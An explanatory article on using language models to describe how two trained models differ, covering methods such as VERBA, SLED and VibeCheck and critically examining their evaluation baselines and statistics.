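# Using language models to describe how two trained models differ, and the risks of auditing with such descriptions

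## Why models with the same score can behave differently

Researchers use language models to describe how two other trained models differ, and they use these descriptions alongside benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. Two models with the same accuracy can still treat many inputs differently, because accuracy doesn't show which cases each model got right. The models may be classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few categories, or language models, which write text. Classifiers are easier to start with because it is easy to count the inputs on which two of them differ.

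Take two classifiers, A and B, that answer yes or no on the same 100 cases and get 80 right each. Their results might overlap like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 70 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers, A and B, each score 80% on the same 100 cases. Only A is right on 10 cases, and only B is right on another 10. Their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give different outputs, is therefore 20%. Replacing A with B would leave the score at 80% but reverse the answer in one case in five.

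### How much room equal accuracy leaves

Write $a$ and $b$ for the two accuracies and $r$ for the share of cases that both models get right. A alone is right on $a - r$ of the cases and B alone on $b - r$. In a yes/no task two wrong answers are the same answer, so these are the only disagreements, and the disagreement rate is

$$d = a + b - 2r.$$

The accuracies fix $a$ and $b$ but not $r$. The disagreement rate $d$ is smallest when the weaker model also makes every mistake the better model makes, and it then equals the difference in accuracy. If the error rates add up to no more than 100%, as they do for any two models that beat guessing, $d$ is largest when the two never make a mistake on the same case, and it then equals the sum of the error rates. For A and B, $d$ can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of image classifiers with human observers,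 gives the same limits in terms of agreement. With more than two categories the limits are the same, but two models can also give different wrong answers to the same case. If A and B did so on all 10 cases that both got wrong, their disagreement rate would rise from 20% to 30%.

A and B disagree on 20% of cases, which is less than chance would produce. If they made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on 64 cases, both be wrong on 4, and disagree on 32. So they share more of their mistakes than chance predicts. Accurate classifiers often agree simply because both are mostly right, so *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could take. For A and B, this is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean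 that they erred on exactly the same cases, and 0 that their errors overlapped no more than chance predicts.

### Many models fit the same data

Models with the same score can behave differently because a dataset rarely singles out one best model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for problems where several models are almost equally accurate but make conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no straight line can separate the positive groups from the negative ones. Four different lines each classify 75 points correctly, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two of these lines therefore disagree on 50 points, the most possible for two models with 25 errors each, and the data give no reason to prefer either one.

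The same thing happens with real records, though less dramatically. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, which records rearrests of defendants in the United States. The most accurate one they could find was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases. They then searched for the linear classifier that disagreed with it most while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy, and found one that changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one linear classifier within that margin would give a different prediction. These are worst cases from a deliberate search. When the team instead fitted 1,100 classifiers with varied settings, as a developer might, the figures fell to 7% and 10%. Retraining a handful of models can therefore reveal such disagreement but can't rule it out.

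Quantization can change a language model's behavior without any new training. It stores the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with fewer bits each so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with their quantized versions. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on a two-option test of pronoun resolution both before and after quantization to 6 bits, but the two versions both answered correctly on only 29.4% of the questions. By the formula above, they disagreed on about 45%. This much disagreement is unsurprising, because 52% is close to chance on a two-option test and two sets of random guesses would disagree on about half the questions.

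Results on ARC, a set of school science questions on which the models do much better, are more informative. Mistral-7B got 80.8% of them right, its 6-bit version got 71.0% right, and both were right on 68.2%. Rababah and colleagues count the other 31.8% as flipped decisions, which can't be correct, because both versions got some of those questions wrong. The accuracies imply that exactly one version was right on about 15%. Even that figure may overstate the effect of compression. The whole ten-point drop appears at 8 bits, the mildest setting, and accuracy then stays flat down to 4 bits. That pattern could come from a difference in how the team scored the original model.

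Two models can differ even when their disagreement rate is zero. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives the example of two classifiers that make identical yes/no predictions, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A bank or court that acts on the risk estimate could treat that person differently depending on which model it uses.

### Who needs the difference spelled out

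Someone choosing between two models with equal scores would want to know on which inputs they behave differently. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) mention this case and the case where a developer updates a deployed model with new training data. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues point out in *What Changed?* that an updated model may behave differently from its predecessor for some segments of the population while overall accuracy stays the same. Auditors more often want to know about side effects. For example, if a developer trains a language model to refuse fewer harmless requests, an auditor wants to know what else changed.

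People can answer such questions by reading outputs side by side, but the work grows quickly with the number of models. $N$ models form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 models form 190 pairs, and comparing outputs on 100 inputs for each pair means 19,000 readings. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) argues for giving the job to a language model, partly because documentation written for one model at a time doesn't help much with comparisons.

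### Rules as an earlier answer

Before researchers used language models to describe how two models differ, they used programs that expressed the disagreements as rules. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such program, DeltaXplainer. It runs two classifiers on their pooled training data and labels each case by whether they disagree. It then trains a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, to predict that label, and turns every branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule. For two versions of a loan-approval model, one trained before and one after an artificial shift in the applicants' data, it returned four rules. One rule covers 199 cases, or 2% of the data, in which the applicant has a salary above about 170,825, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most about 130 (the shift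 made some ages unrealistically high).

Rules like this are exact, and a program can check them. They work less well when the differences are small or scattered. On a dataset from an electricity market, the tree found 84% of the disagreements after a large shift in the data, but only 39% after a small random disturbance. In the second case it still classified 93% of all cases correctly as agreement or disagreement, because disagreements were rare. Finding that 39% took about 60 rules, and limiting the list to about two reduced the share found to 25%. Haldar and colleagues instead fit two joined decision trees, one for each model, so that a reader sees each difference next to the logic the models share.

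Both methods need inputs that come as a table of named quantities, but a film review is text, with no column that records its tone. *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* (Malladi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentiment classifiers, one of which recognises sarcasm while the other reads it literally. A lay reader can easily understand "They disagree on sarcastic reviews", and it is hard to see what rule over word counts would replace it. But this description is less exact than a rule, because two readers can disagree about whether a review is sarcastic. A person or a program therefore has to decide which reviews are sarcastic, case by case, before anyone can test the claim.

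### Proposing statements and checking them

Most systems that describe how two models differ gather outputs from both and show a sample to a language model, the describer, which writes statements of the differences. Each testable statement is a hypothesis, for example "Model A uses tables more often than Model B". A second language model call, the judge, then checks whether the hypothesis holds for each of a further set of outputs. This set should be held-out data, meaning inputs and outputs that the describer was not shown. Ten examples nearly always contain some accidental pattern, and if the describer reports it, a test on the same ten examples will confirm it.

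The scheme goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which compared collections of text rather than models. The describer was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Because it could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, the team showed it five texts from each collection, used different texts each round, and gathered 60 hypotheses. The judge was a smaller question-answering model. Given a hypothesis such as "is more positive" and a pair of texts, one from each collection, it classified whether the hypothesis was true of the first text compared with the second. After testing each hypothesis on 400 random pairs, the system ranked the hypotheses by how well they distinguished the collections and kept the best five.

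The team tried this on 54 datasets for which people had already written a description. It counted a success when at least one of the five hypotheses came close to the human wording. On its own, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the datasets. Adding the judge, without changing the describer, raised this to 31%. Fine-tuning the describer, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, raised it to 61%, and a larger version of GPT-3 reached 76%.

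Some of the hypotheses were better than the human descriptions. Researchers had long used one dataset to test subjective against objective writing. The system described one half as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which is where the sentences came from. For a dataset of spam messages, it proposed that spam contains more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues followed this up by giving ten of their own work messages that contained links to a classifier with 99% accuracy on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed.

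The strict separation of data came a year later, when Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, split every collection in half. The describer worked from one half, and human raters used the other to test a hypothesis $h$ by its validity:

$$V(h) = \text{(share of A's texts for which } h \text{ holds)} - \text{(share of B's texts for which } h \text{ holds)}.$$

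Raters could also give partial certainty, which is averaged into the shares. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, and human raters gave this difference a validity of 0.16 on the held-out half of the data. The language-model judge's figure was 0.38, on the half that the describer had drawn on. The judge's estimate was higher than the human one in all five examples that the team discusses in detail. Both the judge and the data differed between the two figures, so it isn't clear which caused the gap, but either is a reason not to report the language-model judge's figure as the result. The team also used statistical tests to drop differences that chance could explain.

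One of those five examples compares two models. The team trained two classifiers on different datasets to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then collected the cases that only one of them got right. These correspond to the two cells of 10 in the table for A and B. The two sets of cases differed in how often they had an informal tone, such as slang. It is less certain which classifier was better at informal text, because the team reported that one was better but gave an explanation that implies the other was.

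### From classifiers to language models

Language models can be compared in the same way, except that there is usually no single right answer. The evidence is therefore what each model writes in response to a prompt set, a list of inputs given to both. The 2023 collection of problems from Zhong and colleagues already included some that compare texts from two language models.

An auditor with access to the models themselves can also compare their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an input. Activations can differ between two models even where the outputs match. They are hard to interpret directly, but a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break them into many features, each meant to represent one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a request for medical advice. A describer can then work from the features that differ. Sometimes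 the whole difference between two models is in an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the rest, and the auditor can examine the adapter separately.

Checking whether a describer is right is easier when the correct answer is known in advance. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known behaviour, so that they can test whether an auditing method finds it. Zhong and colleagues did the equivalent with text. They had a language model write 300 pairs of collections of text. Each pair differed in one way that was relevant to a stated question, such as sport versus art, and in a more conspicuous way that was irrelevant, such as English versus French. GPT-4, acting as the describer, was told the question. It named the relevant difference in 8% of the pairs when the system picked one of its hypotheses at random,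 and in 27% when a judge picked the best one.

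## Comparing two classifiers from their predictions

The simplest way to have a language model compare two classifiers is to show it a table of inputs with both models' predictions. VERBA, the method of Doda and colleagues, does this and needs nothing from the classifiers except their outputs. Its published scores look high, but two similar classifiers agree on most inputs, so a reader who knows one model's answers can predict most of the other's without any description.

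### How VERBA writes and tests a description

VERBA runs both classifiers on a sample of rows from a dataset. It then gives the describer each input followed by the two predictions, written as JSON, a text format that labels every value. In one dataset, each row describes a blood donor by the months since their last donation, the number of donations, the volume of blood donated and the months since their first donation. The classifiers predict whether the person gave blood in March 2007.

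In the rest of the prompt, the describer is given information about the dataset and the type of model and told to describe how the two decision boundaries differ. A decision boundary is the line or surface where a classifier switches from one answer to another. The describer has to find where the outputs differ and where they agree, name the features that matter most, and give numerical ranges instead of words like "high" or "low". It must not quote individual rows, because they could contain sensitive information.

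Doda and colleagues tried four describers, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. They evaluated each description with a simulation test, in which another language model, the evaluator, received the description and new rows with one classifier's outputs, and had to predict the other classifier's outputs. They used the same evaluator for every describer.

The team used three datasets. The blood data and a diabetes dataset have yes/no answers, while the third has cars labelled in four classes from "unacceptable" to "very good". On each dataset they compared pairs of logistic regression models (which add up weighted features), pairs of decision trees, and pairs of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, which are small neural networks). They made each pair by training a base model and then altering it. For an MLP they multiplied the weights by random noise, and for a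 tree they changed the settings and added noise to the thresholds at which it splits. They adjusted the noise until the two models differed in accuracy by at most five percentage points and disagreed on 15–20%, 20–25% or 25–30% of cases. Random noise may not produce a difference that can be described in a sentence, so these pairs could be harder to describe than a real model and its update.

The paper's printed descriptions don't always agree. For one pair of logistic regression models on the blood data, Claude describes a region where Model 1 predicts a donation and Model 2 predicts none. GPT-4o describes an overlapping region where the predictions are reversed. At least one description is wrong about the overlap, unless Claude and GPT-4o were given the models in different orders. Both descriptions also put the months since the last donation between about −90 and −60, presumably because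 the team had rescaled the data. A person would have to undo the rescaling before using either description.

For a pair of decision trees on the car data, three language models all described Model 2 as more lenient. But GPT-4o linked this to cars with low maintenance costs, and Gemini linked it to cars with high ones. Someone asking which cars Model 2 treats differently would get opposite answers from the two.

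### Match, mismatch and overall accuracy

VERBA reports three scores. Match accuracy is the share of correct predictions on rows where the two classifiers agree, and mismatch accuracy is the share on rows where they disagree. Overall accuracy covers all rows. With a disagreement rate $d$, the three are related by

$$\text{overall} = (1-d)\times\text{match} + d\times\text{mismatch}.$$

The table gives the scores for Gemini's descriptions of models that disagree on 20–25% of cases. The average column is the mean of match and mismatch accuracy. The last column gives overall accuracy when Gemini also received the models' internal structure.

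| Models | Dataset | Match | Mismatch | Average | Overall | Overall, structure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Blood | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | Car | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree | Blood | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Decision tree | Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
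| Decision tree | Car | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| MLP | Blood | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MLP | Diabetes | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MLP | Car | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Doda and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which gets half of the yes/no predictions right. Their headline figure is an overall accuracy of up to 80% for decision trees that disagree on 20–25% of cases. But the evaluator is given the other model's outputs. If it ignored the description and copied them, it would get every match right and every mismatch wrong. Its overall accuracy would then be $1-d$, where $d$ is the disagreement rate, or 75–80% for these pairs.

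In the first row of the table, the description adds little. If the models disagree on 22.5 of every 100 data rows, the middle of the band, copying gets 77.5 right. An evaluator with the description gets about 14 of the 22.5 disagreements right, but gets about 13 of the other 77.5 rows wrong. The net gain is about one row in a hundred, for an overall accuracy of about 79% (the paper reports 80%). Across the table, six of the nine overall scores without structure are above 0.775, by at most about 0.055. The other three, all on the car data, are below it.

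Overall accuracy tends to fall as the models disagree more, and the copying baseline accounts for part of this trend. Copying also becomes less accurate, falling from about 82% in the lowest band of disagreement to about 72% in the highest. Doda and colleagues attribute the trend to the problem getting more complex. When Claude described decision trees on the diabetes data, overall accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.78 between those bands. Match accuracy only fell from 0.93 to 0.92 and mismatch accuracy from 0.57 to 0.55, so most of the overall fall came from having more disagreements in the test.

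### Does the description help at all?

The average of match and mismatch accuracy is a better guide because copying scores only 0.5 on it. On yes/no data, reversing every answer or tossing a coin to decide when to reverse also scores 0.5. Gemini's descriptions of logistic regression models on the blood data score 0.74. The other three describers score between 0.73 and 0.74 on the same task, although their overall accuracies range from 0.73 to 0.79. The describers therefore look about equally good once the effect of copying is removed.

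However, an evaluator can beat 0.5 on the average without reading any description. Classifiers A and B from the first section are both right on 70 of 100 cases, both wrong on 10, and disagree on 20. An evaluator that ignores A's outputs and gives the correct answer for every case predicts B's output on 70 of the 80 matches and 10 of the 20 mismatches. Its match accuracy is 0.88, its mismatch accuracy 0.50, and its average 0.69. No language model can get every case right, but it can get many right by predicting diabetes when glucose is high. Several of the diabetes scores in the table fit this pattern, since match accuracy is high and mismatch accuracy is not far above 0.5.

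Running the evaluator again without the description would settle this. Doda and colleagues' appendix has no such control. One of its tests leaves out the name of the model type, which made little difference, but the evaluator still gets a description. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes the control in its tests of language models' explanations of their own answers. For a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, predictions of its behaviour were 65.7% accurate without its explanations and 69.5% accurate with them. Most of that accuracy therefore didn't depend on the explanations, which closed 11% of the gap to perfect prediction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model in the evaluator's role can bypass the explanation.

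The mismatch scores are also based on few cases. The blood data has about 78 rows for evaluation, so a pair that disagrees on 22.5% of them has about 18 disagreements. One more correct prediction raises mismatch accuracy by almost six percentage points. If the evaluator's true accuracy were 64%, its scores on individual pairs would range from about 42% to 86% by chance alone. Averaging over several pairs narrows this range, but probably less than if each pair had its own test rows.

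### Showing the describer the models' structure

VERBA does much better on decision trees when the describer sees the trees as well as their outputs. On the diabetes data, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.91, and its mismatch accuracy from 0.54 to 0.77. Gemini's descriptions did even better on mismatches, at 0.82. With them, the evaluator gets about 18 of 22.5 disagreements right and only about 5 of the 77.5 agreements wrong, so it clearly beats copying.

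For logistic regression and MLPs, showing the weights usually changed the scores by a few points at most. This is a little surprising for logistic regression, because a handful of weights specify the whole model. The form of the description may partly explain it. A tree splits its inputs at thresholds, so numerical ranges can describe its decisions exactly. Two logistic regression models disagree in the space between two sloping boundaries, which ranges for single features fit badly. The describer would have to write down a weighted sum, and the evaluator would have to calculate it for each row.

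The gain on trees may also come more from copying thresholds than from finding a pattern. A describer that sees both trees can restate their rules in prose for the evaluator. This is useful if a person wants to read the rules, but a program could compare the two trees without a language model.

Doda and colleagues could have compared VERBA with a program on all three datasets, since the inputs are tables. They discuss training an interpretable model to predict one classifier's outputs from the inputs and the other classifier's outputs, but exclude it because it produces no natural language and so performs a different task. That is a fair reason to want VERBA's output, but the same test would work on both. The same evaluator, or a program, could apply the rules that Rida and colleagues extract from a tree of disagreements, and the scores would show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing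 prose.

### Models trained on different data

In a further experiment, Doda and colleagues trained one classifier on the original blood data and the other on a copy in which they had reversed the sign of 25% of the values for months since the last donation. This change weakens the feature's link to the outcome, so the second classifier would probably learn to rely on it less. That would be a systematic difference between the models, although the team presents the experiment as a test without any.

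This may be why the logistic regression models were easy to describe. Mismatch accuracy was 0.82 with GPT-4o, 0.88 with Claude and 0.96 with Gemini, though only 0.67 with Llama. The scores for Claude, Gemini and Llama fit the formula for overall accuracy only if the two models disagreed on roughly 40% of the rows. Copying would then score about 60%, well below the 0.76–0.81 that these describers reached. (GPT-4o's overall score of 0.70 is lower than both its match and its mismatch accuracy, which the formula doesn't allow for a single pair.)

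The descriptions did worse on trees and MLPs, with mismatch accuracies of 0.60 to 0.71. By the same arithmetic, most of these pairs probably disagreed on around a tenth of the rows, so copying one model's predictions would score about 0.90, compared with a best overall accuracy of 0.88 using the descriptions. VERBA seems to help most when two models differ often and in one main respect.

### Inputs made to show a difference

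VERBA depends on a sample with enough disagreements. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 200 rows will contain about two such cases, too few to show a pattern. Malladi and colleagues' method, SLED, avoids this problem by constructing inputs on which the models disagree and others on which they agree.

SLED starts from a random input $s$ and changes it step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the input is from what the method is looking for:

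$$L(s) = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_1(s), f_2(s)\big) + \beta\, d(O, s).$$

Here $f_1(s)$ and $f_2(s)$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to each category. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when one classifier gives a low probability to a category that the other gives a high probability. Reducing the loss makes the classifiers' predictions more similar when $\alpha = 1$ and more different when $\alpha = -1$. At each step, SLED computes how a small change in each feature would affect the loss, then adjusts the features to reduce it.

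The other term keeps the input realistic. It measures the Mahalanobis distance $d$ between $s$ and a set $O$ of ten real inputs. This distance accounts for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The limit on $d$ is the mean distance within $O$ plus one standard deviation. If $d$ exceeds the limit, SLED sets $\beta$ to 10 so that the distance dominates the loss. Otherwise, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the search can focus on agreement or disagreement. SLED keeps an input once it is within the limit and the models agree or disagree as intended.

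Malladi and colleagues collected 30 inputs of each kind and gave them to the describer, usually GPT-4o. They prompted it to write a short paragraph in the form "The models diverge when ... The models converge when ...". For two hate speech classifiers, the describer wrote that they diverge on frustration, sarcasm or ironic criticism and converge on constructive dialogue and empathy. The description doesn't specify which classifier labels the sarcastic posts as hate speech, so an auditor would have to run both models on some sarcastic posts to find out.

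Text needs extra steps because a method can't change a sentence by a small amount, as it can a number. SLED therefore works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a sentence inside a model. It learns a mapping from one classifier's embeddings to the other's, then searches for embeddings on which the two classifiers agree or disagree. To turn these into readable text, it takes the nearest sentences from a collection that the language model GPT-4.1 wrote for the task, rather than from real user text or reviews. The published algorithm doesn't check that classifiers that disagree on an embedding also disagree on its nearest sentence.

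Removing the distance term lowered the descriptions' accuracy on real inputs by 19 percentage points on average, to near 50% on most of the ten tabular tasks. Accuracy on the constructed inputs fell by only 14 points. On a dataset about rice grains, the descriptions produced without the term still correctly predicted 92% of the constructed cases, but only 53% of the real ones.

But even with the distance term, some constructed inputs are impossible. One example from a census dataset is a woman listed as a husband, who has never worked but spends 46 hours a week in a transport job. Ten real inputs are also too few to determine the Mahalanobis distance in every direction for the wine dataset, which has eleven features, because that requires more inputs than features. The appendix must also contain a mistake, because it lists the same ten inputs from a banknote dataset as cases of both agreement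 and disagreement.

### How well SLED's descriptions predict disagreement

Malladi and colleagues test a description by giving it to an evaluator along with an input and asking whether the two classifiers agree on that input. They call the share of correct answers faithfulness on the constructed inputs that the describer saw, and simulatability on new, real inputs. Faithfulness here is like a score on training data, and simulatability is like a score on held-out data. Elsewhere, faithfulness usually means how well an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning.

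The set of new inputs contains equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, so an evaluator that always answers "agree" scores 50%, which removes the copying problem from the test. For a yes/no classifier, predicting whether the models agree is the same as predicting one model's output from the other's, so simulatability corresponds to the average of match and mismatch accuracy in VERBA. SLED scored 0.72 on ten tabular tasks, and VERBA's averages for yes/no data are mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. The datasets and models differ, so these scores don't show which method is better, but they suggest that SLED's more elaborate search brings no large gain at these disagreement rates.

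SLED's average faithfulness on the tabular tasks was 0.76. It varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Faithfulness | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Wine quality | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| MAGIC Gamma (telescope signals) | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Nursery applications | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car evaluation | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The wine descriptions fit the examples they came from almost perfectly but predict real cases only a little better than guessing. The one printed among the paper's examples gives long lists of ranges for agreement and disagreement that overlap so much that a typical wine can satisfy both lists. Malladi and colleagues found high faithfulness even when the describer was given only five examples, and they suggest that it may describe each example instead of a general pattern. A stronger describer, GPT-4.1, raised faithfulness to 0.85 but simulatability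 only from 0.72 to 0.74, which fits that explanation.

The last three rows are harder to explain, because the evaluator was close to chance on the inputs the describer had seen but did better on inputs it hadn't. These three tasks have features with a few fixed values, such as the mark in a tic-tac-toe square. A search that changes numbers in small steps works poorly on such features, so the constructed inputs may have been too odd to show a clear pattern. But it is then unclear how the describer learned enough from them to predict real cases. Running the evaluator without the description would show whether it could have predicted these cases anyway.

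SLED easily beat the other methods the team tried on tabular data. LIME and two versions of MaNtLE scored about 0.5 on both measures, and Anchors scored 0.28 on faithfulness and 0.31 on simulatability. The team had to adapt all of these methods, because LIME and Anchors normally explain single predictions and MaNtLE describes one classifier at a time. A score of 0.31 on a two-way question is far worse than guessing. If the evaluator always gave one of the two answers, reversing its answers would have scored 0.69. Anchors' rules apply to few inputs, so perhaps the evaluator handled all inputs outside a rule wrongly, but whatever the reason, beating Anchors is little evidence that SLED works well.

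The team could have made more suitable comparisons. It mentions the joint trees of Haldar and colleagues but says that this method needs the training data, which the experiment's versions of LIME and Anchors also used in full. The team also did not give the describer a sample of real agreements and disagreements on the tabular tasks, as VERBA would. That comparison would show whether constructing inputs is worthwhile.

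On text, SLED was compared with a language model that had full access to the classifiers' training data. Across three tasks, SLED scored 0.77 on faithfulness and 0.67 on simulatability, while the language model scored 0.59 and 0.57. The gap was widest for sentiment analysis, where the simulatability scores were 0.67 and 0.38, and narrowest for hate speech, where they were 0.70 and 0.63.

The team also asked ten people, all with at least some university study in computer science, to predict from SLED's descriptions whether the two classifiers would agree. They were right 63.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on a balanced set of inputs, but no group worked without a description, so we can't tell how much the descriptions helped. The participants rated the descriptions 4.61 out of 5 for informativeness, even though they got more than a third of the cases wrong.

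### Choosing between the two methods

In practice, VERBA and SLED differ mainly in the access they require. VERBA needs a sample of inputs and both classifiers' predictions, so it works on any type of model, including one run by an outside company. SLED needs the weights of both classifiers to calculate how each change to an input affects the loss. Malladi and colleagues describe the access it needs as minimal, which is true only of access to the training data. SLED also can't handle decision trees, because their outputs jump at thresholds instead of changing smoothly.

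VERBA shows the describer a random sample, so disagreements appear about as often as they occur, and the describer can see each model's outputs. SLED always shows 30 cases of each kind, whether the classifiers disagree on 1% or 30% of real inputs. Its descriptions may therefore reveal a rare difference, but not how rare it is. To estimate that, an auditor could then run both classifiers on ordinary inputs and count the disagreements that fit the description. SLED has an advantage for confidential tabular data because it sends the describer mostly invented rows, while VERBA sends real ones.

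In other work, a language model helps choose the evidence. Hyeon-Woo, Oh and colleagues (2026) start from numerical results for two models under different conditions in *From Numbers to Narratives*. They report that a language model with a simple prompt often leaves out critical conditions, and that non-experts often can't easily tell. Their method, Condenser, repeatedly revises the description to cover more of the observed differences in fewer words. An extended version adds a second language model that picks further conditions to evaluate while the description is being revised.

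## Comparing two language models on a fixed set of prompts

Counting the inputs on which two models differ works for classifiers but not for language models. If an auditor asks two language models how to store fresh basil, their answers will almost certainly differ in wording. Two answers from the same model will almost certainly differ too, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. The disagreement rate is therefore close to 100% even for models that behave alike, so the auditor has to look for differences that recur over many prompts.

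Differences in style, length and content are hard to separate because they vary together. A longer answer has more room for headings, examples and warnings, so a model that writes more will probably use more of each, and a describer may report one difference as several. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with people's answers to the same questions. Its system listed ten differences, including that ChatGPT's answers were longer, more thorough and more comprehensive. Human annotators had recorded those three as a single observation.

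### Finding axes of difference with VibeCheck

VibeCheck looks for axes along which two models' outputs differ, and later methods build on it. Each axis, called a vibe, has a low end and a high end, such as formal and friendly. The describer, GPT-4o, reads five prompts at a time with both models' outputs and proposes axes. The system repeats this until it has covered 20 prompts, then keeps the axes that come up most often.

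Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then compare the outputs in a validation set on every axis. A judge scores a pair 1 if Model A's output is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal or the axis doesn't apply. Language models' judgements can depend on which output comes first, so each judge sees every pair in both orders. If its answer changes with the order, the pair scores 0.

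VibeCheck drops an axis if the two judges agree little more than they would by chance, or if the mean score is below 0.05. The score threshold is low, since an axis meets it if A scores higher on 52.5% of the prompts and lower on the other 47.5%. A simple classifier then learns to predict from the scores which model wrote which output, and the describer proposes further axes for the pairs it gets wrong. A second classifier predicts which output a user preferred.

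Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on models that were current in 2024 or earlier. Guessing would identify the model half the time.

| Task | Models | Model identified | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 61% |
| News summaries | Command X against TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% |
| Maths solutions | Llama 405B against GPT-4o | 97% | 73% |
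| Image captions | GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 89% |

The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose one. Llama 3 was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on knowledge tests. VibeCheck found that Llama 3 used more humour, more bold and italic type and more examples, and commented less on ethics. Users tended to prefer answers with these traits, but their preferences also depended on the task. Humorous answers tended to be preferred on writing prompts and rejected on science and coding prompts.

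As a baseline, the team had GPT-4o write a general list of ten axes on which language models commonly differ. This list identified the model 72% of the time and predicted preferences 61% of the time. Looking at the outputs therefore improved identification by eight percentage points but didn't improve the prediction of preferences.

The preference figures for maths and summaries are weaker than they look. GPT-4o won 76% of the maths comparisons, so always guessing GPT-4o would beat the 73% in the table if the held-out questions had a similar win rate. Command X won 71% of the summary comparisons, but the axes predicted the winner in only 61%. The preferences on both tasks also came from two language models. One was GPT-4o, which judged its own solutions in the maths comparison.

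A high identification rate doesn't mean the differences matter, either. In the maths comparison, the team used only questions that both models had answered correctly. Llama 405B puts its solutions under headings such as "Step 1" and GPT-4o usually doesn't, so a program that searched only for these headings could probably identify which model wrote most of the solutions.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, met a similar problem when they had a language model summarise one model's strengths and weaknesses in a subject. A second language model then had to match two models' summaries to their answers. On questions about AI risk, it was right 74–80% of the time with the summaries and 90–95% of the time with a few sample answers instead. When the team cut the answers down to the chosen option, the summaries worked better than the samples, so the samples had probably done better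 because they contained stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

VibeCheck also missed two differences that annotators had noticed when they compared ChatGPT with people: ChatGPT makes up facts, and it keeps strictly to the question where people digress. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both misses to weaknesses of the describer. They also report that repeated runs can produce different axes, so an auditor who runs VibeCheck once may see only some of the differences it can find.

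### A pipeline that reads pairs of answers

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) turns VibeCheck's approach into a pipeline that produces separate hypotheses, and compares it with one based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Both pipelines need only the models' outputs, so an outside auditor can use them on a commercial model.

The team took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and collected one answer from each model to each prompt. It kept another 500 prompts as held-out data. The language-model pipeline then has four steps:

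1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences, stating which model shows each one.
2. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, converts each difference into an embedding and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The pipeline looks up which model each difference in the cluster originally referred to, and assigns the hypothesis to the model with the majority.

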